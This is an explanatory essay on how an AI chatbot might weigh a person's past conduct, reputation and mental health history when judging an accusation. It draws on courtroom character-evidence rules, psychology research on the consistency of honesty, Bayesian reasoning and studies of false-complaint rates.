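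People who are afraid of someone need a different kind of help, such as a referral to the police, Clare's Law or a domestic abuse service. A careless referral can waste their time. Pickering says chatbots now send more people to services such as Refuge, but don't work out which organization suits each person.

This answer to the objection works only if the refusal is narrow, because explaining why the hospital stay is weak evidence already requires some judgment about Reyes's history. Refusal helps the sister with two brothers least. A model that won't choose between the brothers can only suggest questions to ask each of them, and she may still have to decide whom to believe.

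## The case for limited judgment, on the model of courtroom character evidence

Suppose one of the two brothers in the loan dispute has a recent conviction for forging cheques. A model that refused to judge people would have to leave the conviction out, although their sister would surely want it considered. A model that answered freely might also count his divorce and his years out of work. The middle position would count only the conviction. On this view, a model should assess the claim, use a person's history only where it bears on truthfulness, and give no overall verdict on the person.

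The idea comes from the law of evidence, which controls what jurors may hear about a witness's past. The Federal Rules of Evidence govern this in American federal courts, and most states have similar rules. Lawyers call an attack on a witness's believability "impeachment."

### The American rules

Suppose prosecutors charge the manager with fraud and Dana Reyes testifies against him. Rule 404 begins by banning the propensity inference, so prosecutors can't prove that he falsified these invoices by showing that he once cheated on his taxes. The drafters accepted that character can be relevant, but thought that it usually proves little, distracts jurors from what happened and tempts them to punish a man for his bad character.

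The ban has large exceptions. A defendant may call witnesses to say that he is honest, and prosecutors may then call others to say that he isn't. Either side may also use an earlier act to prove something other than character, such as motive, knowledge or the absence of a mistake. If the manager says he submitted duplicate invoices by accident, prosecutors may be able to show that he submitted similar duplicates in his last job. Jurors can easily conclude from this that he is a cheat, so it is hard in practice to keep such evidence from being used to judge character. Separate rules allow evidence of a defendant's earlier offences of the same kind in sexual assault and child molestation cases.

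Rule 405 governs how to prove character when it is admissible. Witnesses may describe a person's reputation or give their own opinion. They generally may not recount particular acts unless character is itself an issue in the case, as when a newspaper that called a man a thief defends a libel suit by proving that he is one. However, a lawyer who cross-examines a character witness may ask about particular acts. The drafters restricted evidence of particular acts because, although they considered it the most convincing evidence of character, they thought it also carried the greatest risk of prejudice, surprise and delay.

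Rule 608 applies to witnesses such as Reyes. Someone who knows her may testify that she is untruthful or has a reputation for it, but not that she is lazy or bad-tempered. Her supporters may testify that she is truthful only after someone has attacked her truthfulness, so the court doesn't have to hear praise of every witness. On cross-examination, the judge may let a lawyer ask her about a specific act that bears on truthfulness, such as lying on a job application, if the lawyer has a good-faith reason to believe it happened. If she denies it, the lawyer can't call other witnesses to prove it, because the court might then have to hold a second trial about the job application.

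Rule 609 makes an exception for criminal convictions, which a lawyer can prove quickly. The theory is that someone who has committed a serious crime may also be willing to lie under oath. The judge must admit a conviction for a crime that involves dishonesty, such as perjury or fraud, even if the crime was minor. For other serious crimes, the judge must weigh the conviction's value as evidence of untruthfulness against the prejudice it may cause. The test is stricter when the witness is the defendant, because jurors may convict him because of his old crime. It is stricter still once ten years have passed since the conviction or the release from prison, whichever came later.

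Rule 610 forbids lawyers to use a witness's religious beliefs as evidence of whether she is truthful. Courts once turned away witnesses who did not believe that God would punish a lie. A lawyer may still point out that a witness belongs to a church that is a party to the case, because membership could bias her.

In sexual misconduct cases, Rule 412 excludes most evidence of the alleged victim's other sexual behaviour. It protects victims from humiliation, encourages them to come forward, and blocks the old inference that sexually experienced women are likely to lie. The exceptions are narrow, and one covers evidence a defendant has a constitutional right to present.

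Rule 403 lets judges exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice, confusion or wasted time substantially outweighs its value. Judges can use it to exclude evidence that the other rules allow, except convictions for crimes of dishonesty.

### Section 100 and earlier false complaints

England has a simpler test for witnesses in criminal trials. Section 100 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003 covers the "bad character" of anyone except the defendant, which means offences and other reprehensible behaviour. Lawyers may use such evidence only if it is important background to the case, if it has substantial value in proving something of substantial importance, or if all the parties agree. Unless they agree, the judge must give permission, and has to consider what the person did, how often and how long ago. If the argument depends on events being similar, the judge must also consider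 how similar they are.

Rule 404 forbids the propensity inference, but Section 100 lets the judge decide whether the inference is strong enough to matter. A model could apply this test more easily than the American one, because the Section 100 test depends mainly on how much the evidence proves. Much of the American scheme depends on which witness is speaking and who is asking the questions.

Earlier false complaints are a difficult case under both systems. Defendants in sexual offence trials sometimes want to tell the jury that the complainant has made a false accusation before. A false accusation is a lie rather than sexual behaviour, and according to the committee's notes, Rule 412 does not exclude such evidence, although other rules still apply. The dispute is usually over whether the earlier accusation was false, and American courts differ on how much proof of this they require. In England,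 the Court of Appeal held in *R v T; R v H* (2001) that the defence needs a proper evidential basis for saying that the complainant made the earlier statement and that it was untrue.

The US Supreme Court dealt with a similar dispute in *Nevada v. Jackson* (2013). A man accused of raping his former girlfriend wanted police officers to testify that she had reported him before and that they had been unable to corroborate many of her reports. The trial judge let his lawyer question her about those reports but excluded the officers' evidence. A lower court ruled for him, but the Supreme Court reversed, noting that it had never held that the right to confront witnesses entitles a defendant to introduce outside evidence to challenge their credibility.

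### What survives of Reyes's history

If Reyes made the earlier workplace complaint herself, the colleague is presumably suggesting that she accuses people falsely. A lawyer who wanted to ask about the complaint would need a reason beyond the lack of a finding to think she had invented it, and an English judge would want evidence that it was untrue. The rules would therefore keep the complaint out. If Reyes had admitted inventing it, a lawyer could ask her about that, and a model could reasonably take it into account.

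If someone else complained about Reyes, the complaint would be relevant only if it concerned her truthfulness, as an accusation of altering a timesheet would but one of shouting at a supplier would not. A lawyer with good reason to believe that she had altered the timesheet could ask her about it. A model can't ask her, so it would have only an unproved allegation.

The complaint could still be relevant if it involved the same manager, because Reyes or the manager might hold a grudge against the other. American courts treat bias separately from character, and lawyers may prove bias with documents and other witnesses. A model could therefore ask the colleague whether the manager was involved in the earlier complaint.

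The colleague's report that Reyes is "difficult" would not be admissible under Rule 608. The rule admits a reputation for untruthfulness, and the witness who describes it has to know enough about the person's standing to do so. The colleague is only repeating what unnamed people at the office think of Reyes's manner. Being difficult probably wouldn't count as bad character under section 100 either, and a judge could exclude it as irrelevant. The hospital stay raises questions about perception and memory, and courts treat psychiatric evidence separately from character evidence.

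So a model that followed these rules would tell the colleague much the same thing as one that refused to judge Reyes but explained why the rumours were weak evidence. The two would differ if the evidence about her past were stronger. Suppose Reyes had been convicted three years ago of faking receipts. A model that refused to judge her would leave the conviction out, while one that gave verdicts might simply call her dishonest. A model making a limited judgment could say that the conviction is a reason to check the invoices before acting on her word. It should add that two invoices with the same number are just as suspicious whoever found them.

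### Honesty or social standing?

Simon-Kerr argues that the courtroom rules often fail to pick out liars, which would make them a poor model. In her account, impeachment grew out of ideas about honour and still often measures social status. American courts once let lawyers attack a woman's truthfulness by showing that she was unchaste. In 1895 the Missouri Supreme Court said that unchastity had no bearing on a man's character for truth but did affect a woman's. Rules 412 and 610 now exclude some of these judgments about status, but Rule 609 still admits others. Courts used to bar people with serious convictions from testifying. They now let them testify but allow lawyers to tell the jury about the conviction, even when the crime involved no deceit.

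This criticism is much stronger for some convictions than for others. A conviction for drug possession mostly lowers a witness's standing, whereas one for perjury shows that she has lied under oath. How well even a proven lie predicts future lies is an empirical question.

The federal judiciary itself has found problems with Rule 609. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, says that many courts have misapplied the test for defendants who testify by admitting convictions that resemble the crime charged or are otherwise inflammatory. Such convictions are especially likely to persuade jurors that the defendant has done it again, the inference Rule 404 forbids. Appeals courts rarely correct these mistakes. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Luce v. United States* (1984), a defendant who chose not to testify can't appeal the ruling.

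The committee proposed a modest amendment. If the defendant's earlier crime did not involve dishonesty, the conviction's value as evidence would have to *substantially* outweigh its prejudicial effect, instead of merely outweighing it. The committee had already rejected proposals to abolish the rule or to exclude all such convictions. Fourteen of the fifteen public comments strongly supported the amendment, and the committee approved it by 7 votes to 2 in May 2026, with the Justice Department in favour.

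The Judicial Conference Standing Committee (2026) then unanimously recommended the amendment to the Judicial Conference, which makes policy for the federal courts. U.S. Courts, the judiciary's website, listed December 1, 2027 as its projected effective date. But the Conference's executive arm has since intervened and the Justice Department has withdrawn its support, according to Law360's *New Rule On Invoking Defendant's Past Convictions Hits Snag*. The old test remains in force. Even if adopted, the amendment would not help a witness like Reyes, because its stricter test protects only defendants.

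Simon-Kerr's warning about credibility algorithms follows from the courts' habit of confusing honesty with social standing. Software trained on past decisions about whom to believe would learn a good deal about status, but its scores would look like neutral predictions of honesty. Language models may have the same problem, since they are trained on text in which people often dismiss former prisoners or drug users as unreliable.

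A defender of limited judgment can accept most of this. Models could adopt the principle that history must bear on truthfulness, but not the courts' list of what qualifies. They would then ignore the drug conviction, even though a judge might admit it.

### What changes outside a courtroom

A chatbot conversation lacks the safeguards that make some of these rules fair. Rule 608 lets a lawyer raise an unproved act partly because the witness is there to deny or explain it. Reyes isn't there to do either when her colleague talks to the chatbot. This is a reason for a model to be stricter than a court and use only acts that the subject has admitted or that a court or proper investigation has established.

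AI systems should probably reverse the courtroom preference for reputation over particular acts. When a colleague types office gossip into a chatbot, nobody can question the people it came from, but a colleague who reports a fraud conviction can at least be asked for the court record.

The lack of an opposing side calls for a different change. In court, one side attacks a witness and the other defends her, so it makes sense to hold back evidence that she is truthful until someone has questioned her truthfulness. The colleague who tells a model about Reyes has already questioned her truthfulness, and nobody is there to defend her. A model should therefore ask for evidence in her favour, such as whether earlier problems she reported turned out to be real.

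A model also has no equivalent of the judge in a jury trial, who can keep a witness's past from the people who decide the case. It has to decide what to disregard after reading about the hospital stay, and it may not have disregarded the stay even if it says it has. A developer could have one model remove the excluded history before another assesses the claim, but the colleague would still know about it. It may be better to explain to him why the history is weak evidence.

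The absence of a courtroom is also a reason to relax some limits. The rules exist partly to save time and avoid confusing jurors, and neither concern matters much in a private conversation. Even judges don't always have to follow the rules, and it would be strange to hold a worried parent to a stricter standard. Under Rule 104, a judge deciding whether evidence is admissible may consider material that the jury can't hear, unless it is privileged. Judges also look widely at a defendant's past at sentencing.

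The main rules on character evidence are for disputes about whether something happened, which is what the colleague wants to know. The parent choosing a babysitter wants to know how someone will behave. A recent drink-driving conviction is weak evidence of whether the babysitter tells the truth, but it matters a great deal if he will be driving the children. A test based on truthfulness would wrongly exclude it. For decisions like this, a model should consider history relevant to the task.

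The analogy is also awkward if the model is treated as a witness. Rule 608 lets a witness give an opinion of Reyes's character for truthfulness, but courts generally don't let one witness testify that another is telling the truth on the stand, because the jury decides that. Under those rules, a model would be freer to judge Reyes than to judge her claim, which is the reverse of the middle position. It makes more sense to treat the colleague as the juror and the model as an adviser who explains how much each piece of evidence proves.

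### When a chatbot's opinion is the evidence

Suppose the colleague is called to testify at the manager's trial and says that a chatbot found Reyes unreliable. American law has no clear answer to such testimony. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) reproduces the abstract of a forthcoming article in which the law professor Jeffrey Bellin argues that no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. Existing rules require expert witnesses to show that any AI tool they rely on is reliable, but they leave a gap for witnesses who aren't experts.

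Proposed Rule 707 was meant to fill much of this gap. Machine output of a kind that normally requires an expert would have to meet the same reliability standards as expert testimony if it were offered without one. The Advisory Committee published the proposal in August 2025. It held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026). Furman describes the response as mixed. Some commenters saw no problem yet for a rule to solve, but others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said courts were already seeing such evidence, especially in criminal cases. Most thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad.

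In May 2026 the committee revised the draft to cover only artificial intelligence. The new version would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output. In exceptional circumstances a court could accept other proof, such as validation studies that found a low error rate. The side offering the evidence would also have to give reasonable notice. The committee decided to consult technology experts before going further and did not release the draft for public comment.

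As a result, any version of the rule is more than three years from taking effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026). The committee scheduled an October 2026 symposium on whether it needs the rule at all, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are moving towards shelving the project.

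The draft still helps show what a court might want to know before relying on a chatbot's opinion of Reyes. In its note, the committee suggests checking whether the system has been validated in similar circumstances, whether independent evaluators have tested it and whether its output can be reproduced. The colleague would struggle to show any of these. He is unlikely to have a study of how well the chatbot judges accusations in workplaces like his, and he might get a different answer if he told the story differently.

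Bellin would address the gap by extending the definition of hearsay to statements by AI. Courts generally exclude testimony about what another person said outside court, but they make many exceptions, and Bellin thinks this framework could separate good AI evidence from bad. The committee doubts that the hearsay rule applies, because the usual remedy for hearsay is to cross-examine the speaker in court, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. The draft note therefore suggests that judges who admit AI evidence should consider warning jurors not to assume it is reliable just because a machine produced it.

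## Whether past conduct, allegations and reputation predict truthfulness

Courts admit a witness's past fraud conviction on the theory that someone who has lied before is more likely to lie again. An AI system that counts such a conviction against someone relies on the same theory. Psychologists have been testing it for about a century, and their results suggest that past lies predict later ones mainly when the situations are similar.

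### Honesty in different situations

In debates about whether honesty is a character trait, a trait usually means a disposition that holds across different kinds of situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* gives the example of temperance, which should show in what a person eats and drinks, both at home and in restaurants. By the same standard, an honest bookkeeper would tell the truth about her taxes and her weekend as well as about invoices. If honesty worked this way, almost any past lie would be useful evidence about Reyes's accusation.

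In the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave nearly 11,000 American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal when the children thought nobody would find out. A child might copy from an answer key while marking her own test, exaggerate her results in an athletic contest or pocket some coins. *Studies in Deceit* (1928) reported an average correlation of only about 0.23 between behaviour in one kind of test and behaviour in another, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty was mostly a set of habits tied to particular situations.

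*Toward an Integrative Science of the Person* (Mischel, 2004) describes a similar result from 1929, when Theodore Newcomb used daily records of 51 boys in 21 situations at a summer camp to see whether some were consistently more outgoing than others. The average correlation between situations was about 0.14, which shocked Newcomb and eventually drove him into a different branch of psychology. Mischel reviewed decades of such findings in his 1968 book, *Personality and Assessment*, and argued that psychologists were wrong to expect people to keep the same rank on a trait from one situation to the next. Many psychologists read the book as an attack on the idea of personality.

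Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that a single act is a poor measure of a person, much as one exam question is a poor measure of a student. He had students keep daily records of their feelings and behaviour. Records from one day were a poor guide to those from another, but averages over about two weeks often correlated with each other above 0.8.

This improvement follows from a standard formula. If any two acts correlate at r, the average of k acts correlates with the average of k others at kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). With Hartshorne and May's 0.23 and ten acts, that comes to 0.75. But the colleague is asking about one accusation, and the average of k acts correlates with a single further act at r√k / √(1 + (k − 1)r), which is only 0.42 for ten acts. However many of Reyes's acts were recorded, this correlation couldn't exceed 0.48, the square root of 0.23. Epstein's averages are therefore more useful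 to an employer judging how honest Reyes generally is than to someone asking about the invoices.

Mischel accepted that averages reveal real differences between people but thought useful information was lost in averaging. At another summer camp, Mischel and colleagues watched children with behaviour problems over many weeks. One child might turn unusually aggressive when other children approached him to play but stay calm when an adult told him off, while another did the opposite. Both could have the same average level of aggression, yet each child's pattern was stable. Mischel and Philip Peake had earlier found that college students' conscientiousness similarly varied between types of situation but held steady within each type. Lying may depend on the situation more than most behaviour does. W. W. Norton's *The Person-Situation Debate*, a textbook chapter, suggests that how loudly a person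 talks is probably more consistent than what she does to achieve a goal, such as impressing someone.

The best recent evidence on lying fits Mischel's account. *Cheat, cheat, repeat* (Thielmann, Hilbig and colleagues, 2024) tested 1,916 people three times, up to three years apart, on tasks such as reporting the result of a private coin toss. Participants could lie to earn money or avoid tedious work. The researchers could not tell who had lied, but they could estimate how many had because they knew how often people should win by chance. If 70% of people claim to have won a fair coin toss, about two in five of the losers must be lying. The researchers then used a new statistical model to estimate how consistent people's honesty was from one test to another, and found strong consistency in most comparisons.

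These situations were deliberately similar, and participants could lie with no risk of being caught. An accusation against a manager is different, since an investigator can check it and Reyes could lose her job over a false one. Thielmann says in the Max Planck Society's *Once a Liar, always a Liar?* (2025) that past behaviour is a good source of information, but warns against generalizing too freely from one situation to another.

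Even a weak correlation can matter. Suppose one person in ten would lie in each of two situations, and lying in the first correlates at 0.23 with lying in the second. About 31% of those who lied the first time would lie the second time, compared with 8% of those who had been honest. Knowing that someone lied the first time therefore roughly triples the estimated risk, from 10% to 31%, but most people who lied once would still tell the truth the second time.

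### Prolific liars

People differ greatly in how much they lie, which is a stronger reason to look at their history. In *The Prevalence of Lying in America*, Serota, Levine and Boster (2010) asked 1,000 American adults how many lies they had told in the past 24 hours, counting white lies and lies of omission. The average was 1.65, but 60% reported none, and 5.3% told half of all the lies. This 5.3% averaged more than 15 lies each, about 18 times the average for everyone else.

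People who lie often may not report it truthfully, but Serota and Levine (2014) cite research in which people's own reports of lying correlated with other measures of it. They also found a distinct group of prolific liars in Britain. A survey covering one day can't distinguish habitual liars from people who lied more than usual that day, so Serota, Levine and Tony Docan-Morgan later followed 632 people for 91 days. The University of Alabama at Birmingham, where Levine works, reports that they again found that most people told few or no lies and a few people told most of them.

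If Reyes's colleagues have often caught her inventing things, that history is good evidence, and a model should not ignore it. But only about one person in twenty is in the prolific group, and a single old lie doesn't place her there, since 40% of the people surveyed admitted to lying within one day. Many of the lies were probably trivial. People told more of them to family and friends than to strangers, and often falsely praising a sister's cooking does not show that someone would falsely accuse a manager of fraud.

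### How far history should move a judgment

Bayes' rule gives a way to combine a person's history with other evidence. Its simplest form uses odds, so a claim with a 90% chance of being true has odds of 9 to 1 in its favour. The rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that a claim is true before considering a piece of evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers them.

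Suppose the colleague sees the invoices, notices two with the same number, and puts the chance that Reyes is right at 90%. He then learns something about her past that is twice as common among people who make false accusations as among people who make true ones. The likelihood ratio is 1/2, so the odds that she is right fall from 9:1 to 4.5:1, which is still an 82% chance.

The same history matters more when there is little other evidence. If the colleague had started out 50% confident that the invoices were false, the history would have lowered his confidence to 33%. Evidence about the invoices themselves can easily outweigh the history. If he started at 90% and fell to 82%, he might then find that the supplier had no record of delivering the goods. That result is perhaps ten times as likely if the invoices are false as if they are genuine, so it would raise the odds that they are false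 to 45 to 1, or about 98%.

The likelihood ratio is hard to find because it requires comparing how often people who make false accusations and people who make true ones have an earlier complaint on file that was closed without a finding. The colleague may consider only that false accusers often have one. True accusers may have one just as often, in which case the ratio is 1 and the complaint is worthless as evidence. Someone who handles a company's accounts, for example, sees more irregularities than most employees do, and may have filed several reports for that reason.

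Askers may also start with too low an estimate of a person's honesty. PsyPost's *New psychology research shows people consistently overestimate how much others lie* describes experiments in which participants guessed what share of their peers would cheat for money. Across 31 comparisons, they overestimated by an average of 13.6 percentage points. If the colleague made an error of that size, starting at 76% instead of 90%, the same history would lower his estimate to 61%. If he had already heard the rumours about Reyes when he chose his starting figure, he would be counting them twice.

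### Three reports from one source

Rumours are especially easy to count twice. Suppose the colleague thinks there is a 20% chance that Reyes makes up accusations, or odds of 1 to 4. Three people in the office then tell him that she does, and each report is twice as likely if the suspicion is true as if it is false. If the three have seen different incidents and haven't influenced one another, he can multiply the odds by 2 three times, which gives 8 to 4, or a 67% chance.

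But all three may have heard the story from the manager. If so, their agreement adds nothing to what the manager said, and the colleague should multiply by 2 only once, which makes the odds 2 to 4, or 33%. The same three statements would then lead him to think that Reyes probably doesn't invent accusations, rather than that she probably does.

Real cases usually fall between first-hand observation and rumour. A coworker who has been told that Reyes exaggerates may notice every exaggeration and overlook the reports that turned out to be right. The coworker saw the reports first-hand, but which ones they remember depends partly on the rumour.

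A model that searches the web has the same problem on a larger scale. If a local newspaper reports an accusation against Reyes, another site may copy the article, a people-search company may summarize it, and a forum may discuss the summary. The model then finds four pages and may describe the accusation as widely reported. It would do better to trace each page to its source, and shared wording or misspellings can help reveal copying. If it can't establish whether the pages are independent, it should disclose this and treat them as one report.

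Researchers make this mistake too. Serota and colleagues trace the popular claim that people tell one or two lies a day to a 1996 study of 77 students and 70 members of the local community. The community members were not chosen to represent the public, but later writers cited the result until it became accepted as fact. The average turned out to be about right for Americans as a whole, but it doesn't describe most people, who report telling no lies on a given day.

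### Complaints that Reyes made and complaints against her

What an earlier complaint is worth depends on who made it and how it ended. The colleague mentioned one that was closed without a finding, but it could have ended in other ways:

| How it ended | If Reyes made the complaint | If someone complained about Reyes |
|---|---|---|
| Proven | It counts in her favour, because she was right before. | It counts against her if she deceived someone. |
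| Withdrawn | She may have invented it, made a mistake or been afraid to continue. | The accuser may have invented it, made a mistake or given up. |
| Unresolved | Nobody knows whether she was right. | Nobody knows whether she did it. |
| Disproven | She was wrong, which counts against her honesty only if she knew it. | It should not count against her. |

*Motives for Filing a False Allegation of Rape*, a Dutch study, counted a complaint as false only if the complainant withdrew it and said that no rape had happened, and other evidence showed what had happened instead. This test is much stricter than treating a withdrawn complaint as a confession, as people often do. In one case, a woman said a stranger had raped her in an alley. Security cameras showed she had not been there, and she then admitted having had consensual sex with her boyfriend, whose DNA matched. She said she had invented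 the rape out of fear of her father.

An unresolved complaint can also be proved true years later. In Cuyahoga County, Ohio, prosecutors reopened old sexual assault cases after laboratories tested evidence kits that police had left in storage. The Cuyahoga County Prosecutor's Office reports that the resulting charges involved more than 1,000 victims and that over 93% of the completed cases ended in conviction. These results show that many people whose complaints had been left unresolved were telling the truth. The 93% figure can't be applied to unresolved complaints in general, because prosecutors charged only the cases with good evidence.

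### How often complaints are false

Most research on false complaints concerns sexual assault, and the results depend heavily on what researchers count as false. A 2006 review by the criminologist Philip Rumney found about twenty studies, with estimates from under 2% to more than 40%. Lisak and colleagues (2010), in *False Allegations*, argued that a report counts as false only if a thorough investigation produces evidence that no crime took place, and that an officer's doubts about the complainant are not enough. They picked out eight studies that largely met their standards, and these put the rate between 2% and 10%.

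Ferguson and Malouff (2016), in *Assessing Police Classifications of Sexual Assault Reports*, combined seven studies, nearly all from the same group, and estimated that 5.2% of reports were *confirmed* to be false, with a margin of error from 3.0% to 8.9%. They said the total would be higher if it included doubtful cases.

Many organizations later left out that qualification. In *A false consensus*, a submission to an Australian law reform inquiry, Papadimitriou and Nankivell (2024) collected statements from public bodies and journalists that research had shown almost all allegations to be true. Most of the statements relied on the 5% figure or on largely the same few studies, so the apparent consensus had few independent sources. Papadimitriou and Nankivell argue that 5% is only a lower bound, because the studies do not count a complaint as false if the complainant withdrew it, police could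 not resolve it, or it ended in acquittal.

Suppose investigators disprove 5 complaints out of 100, confirm 25 and can't settle the other 70. The share of false complaints could in principle be anything from 5% to 75%. Nobody seriously thinks all 70 are false, but the figures don't show how many are. In The Justice Gap, a British law magazine, the criminologist Ros Burnett supports reporting both the lower and upper bounds.

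Australia's national research organisation on women's safety (ANROWS), whose reports Papadimitriou and Nankivell criticized, maintains in *Chuck her on a lie detector* that most allegations are genuine and false ones are rare, though it now adds that the precise rate is difficult to establish. Papadimitriou and Nankivell agree that most allegations are probably true, but argue that the studies can't settle whether false ones are rare. They are right about the studies, but not knowing how many unresolved complaints are false is no evidence that many are.

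Police statistics also invite confusion between "false" and "unfounded" reports. Orchowski (2020) cites an analysis of about 85,000 rapes in FBI records, of which 5% were either intentionally false or "baseless". A baseless report did not meet the legal definition of rape, but the person who made it may have described events honestly. NSVRC's *False Reporting*, an overview from an American resource centre on sexual violence, also warns that police often mistake a victim's ordinary behaviour for a sign of lying. For *Decoding Disbelief*, researchers examined 5,638 police reports linked to evidence kits that had gone untested. Officers had classed some of these reports as unfounded, deciding without testing the kit that no crime took place.

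People who handle complaints tend to give much higher figures for false reports. Orchowski reports that police officers' guesses ranged from 5% to 90%. In Britain, *A gap or a chasm?* (Kelly, Lovett and Regan, 2005) examined 2,643 reported cases for the Home Office. According to the website XYonline, only 2.5% of them met the official criteria for a false allegation, and police overestimated the number by ignoring their own rules. In the *Study of informal reasoning in judicial agents in sexual aggression cases*, judicial professionals guessed on average that 20% of complaints were false or unfounded. The study compared this with the 5.2% for confirmed false reports, but the professionals' estimate also included unfounded complaints, and it was close to the top of the range found in earlier studies.

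Some of this suspicion comes from treating weak clues as strong ones. Research cited in *#StudentsToo* found that police were most likely to class a report as false or unfounded if the complainant had been drinking, knew the suspect, was unsure of details, did not seem emotional or refused to cooperate. These features also appear in cases with substantial evidence that the assault took place. If they are about as common in true reports as in false ones, their likelihood ratio is close to 1, and an officer can learn almost nothing from them about whether a report is true.

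None of these figures applies directly to Reyes. They come from reports of sexual assault to police, and an accusation of invoice fraud at work involves different motives, risks and evidence. Even the rate for all crimes looks different, at 1.16% in Nuzzo's *False Rape Allegations in the United States, 2006-2010*, though some of the gap may come from how closely police question different kinds of complainant. The studies also count reports, not people, so they don't show how likely someone who has invented one complaint is to invent another. A model can reasonably lower its confidence in a new accusation if the accuser is proven to have invented an earlier one, but it has no good basis for estimating by how much.

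### When reputation is worth something

Reputation is the least precise evidence the colleague offers, but it has some value. *Agreement and Similarity in Self-Other Perceptions of Moral Character* surveyed pairs of people who knew each other well and found that they judged each other's honesty and humility with reasonable accuracy. They also tended to assume that the other person was like themselves. The study measured accuracy by comparing these judgments with how people described themselves, which is an imperfect test because a habitual liar may describe herself as honest.

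Many reputations are not closely tied to how truthful a person is. In *Facebook's Trust Rankings Can't Be Trusted*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill criticized a secret score that Facebook gave its users, based on how trustworthy other users thought they were. O'Neill points out that a good or bad reputation can be undeserved. Bernie Madoff, for example, stole the savings that people had entrusted to him because of his good reputation.

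O'Neill thinks ratings work fairly well for standardized things such as hotel chains if raters report their own experience and not merely their attitudes, and if there are enough raters, from varied backgrounds, to be representative. Even ratings that met both conditions would be less reliable for Reyes than for a hotel chain, because people aren't standardized. The office's opinion of her may well meet neither condition, particularly if most of the people who call her difficult work for the manager she has accused.

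The colleague could learn more from someone who has checked her work. An outside auditor who has gone through five years of her accounts can say how many of the problems she reported were real, which is better evidence of her reliability than everything the rest of the office could say about her.

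## Whether mental health records bear on credibility

Even if an auditor vouched for Reyes's past work, the colleague might still worry about her hospital stay for bipolar disorder. This worry differs from one about an old lie, because illness doesn't make a person dishonest. If the stay matters, it is because illness can affect what people notice, how they interpret it and what they later remember.

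A diagnosis alone is a poor guide to any of this, because it describes a pattern of symptoms over months or years, not a person's state on a given day. People with bipolar disorder have episodes of depression and of mania, a state of abnormally high mood and energy, and many are well for long stretches in between. In severe episodes, some lose touch with reality (psychosis). They may hear voices or hold false beliefs despite clear evidence against them (delusions). Reyes would have the same diagnosis whether she was in such a state when she examined the invoices or had been well for ten years.

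Her mental state when she made the accusation matters too. If she was well when she examined the invoices but ill when she described them, her account could be distorted even though she had read them correctly. A note she made while examining the invoices would then be better evidence than her later account.

### Memory and suggestibility

Researchers usually express the gap between patients and healthy people in standard deviations, written *d*. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Even at 0.65, the two groups overlap a great deal. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen patient would score higher than a randomly chosen healthy person about a third of the time. The gap matters more at the bottom of the range, where about 26% of patients would score below the cutoff for the lowest 10% of healthy people.

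*The noise in our brain* (2024), a meta-analysis, found a gap of 0.65 on one measure of source monitoring in people with psychosis. Source monitoring is the ability to tell where an experience came from, such as whether you heard a remark or only imagined it. Someone who confuses the two might sincerely report a threat that the manager never made. The problem may be greater for imagined things than for real ones. In *Is it inside my head?* (2026), 23 people with schizophrenia were worse than 24 healthy people at recognizing words they had imagined, but not significantly worse at recognizing words they had heard. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

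*The Reality Monitoring Deficit as a Common Neuropsychological Correlate* reports that schizophrenia patients with current delusions used lax standards when judging material they had generated themselves, while those without current delusions performed much like healthy people. Current symptoms did not fully explain this bias, because depressed patients who had been delusional in the past also had it, while depressed patients who had never been delusional did not. A history of delusions was therefore more informative about the bias than the diagnosis was.

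People with schizophrenia may also be easier to mislead. *Susceptibility to misleading information under social pressure in schizophrenia* used a standard test in which people answer leading questions about a story, then answer them again under pressure. The 21 patients accepted more false suggestions than the 18 healthy participants and changed more of their answers. This is a good reason to ask a witness with schizophrenia open questions, but a weaker reason to doubt an account she gave before anyone questioned her.

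Laboratory tests don't show how accurately patients describe their own lives. *Reliability and comparability of psychosis patients' retrospective reports of childhood abuse* (Fisher, Craig and colleagues, 2009) compared what patients said with their clinical notes. Agreement, measured by kappa (0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.53 for sexual abuse and 0.39 for physical abuse. The patients' own reports were somewhat more consistent over seven years, at 0.59 and 0.63 respectively, and the severity of their current symptoms had no detectable effect on whether they reported abuse. However, clinical notes often record what patients have said, so they are not independent proof.

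In *A comparison between self-report and interviewer-rated retrospective reports of childhood abuse*, Gayer-Anderson, Reininghaus and colleagues (2020) gave a questionnaire and a detailed interview to 234 people with a first episode of psychosis and a comparison group of 293 people without psychosis. For sexual abuse, agreement between the two methods was similar in patients (0.50) and the comparison group (0.53). For physical abuse, it was lower in patients (0.39) than in the comparison group (0.53). These figures measure consistency, not truth, because both methods rely on the same person's account. Such accounts are imperfect in the general population too. In *Measuring childhood maltreatment to predict early-adult psychopathology*, agreement between reports collected during childhood and what participants said at 18 never exceeded 0.31.

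The findings on bipolar disorder are the most relevant to Reyes, and not all are reassuring. *Neurocognitive functioning in bipolar disorder* describes a meta-analysis of 26 studies of people in remission, meaning between episodes. They had large deficits in verbal learning, with effect sizes of 0.8 or more, and deficits of between 0.5 and 0.8 in immediate and delayed verbal memory. Remaining symptoms and medication may explain part of these deficits. Because the tests measure how well people take in and recall verbal material, the results would matter much more if Reyes were repeating a conversation from last spring than if she can point to two invoices with the same number.

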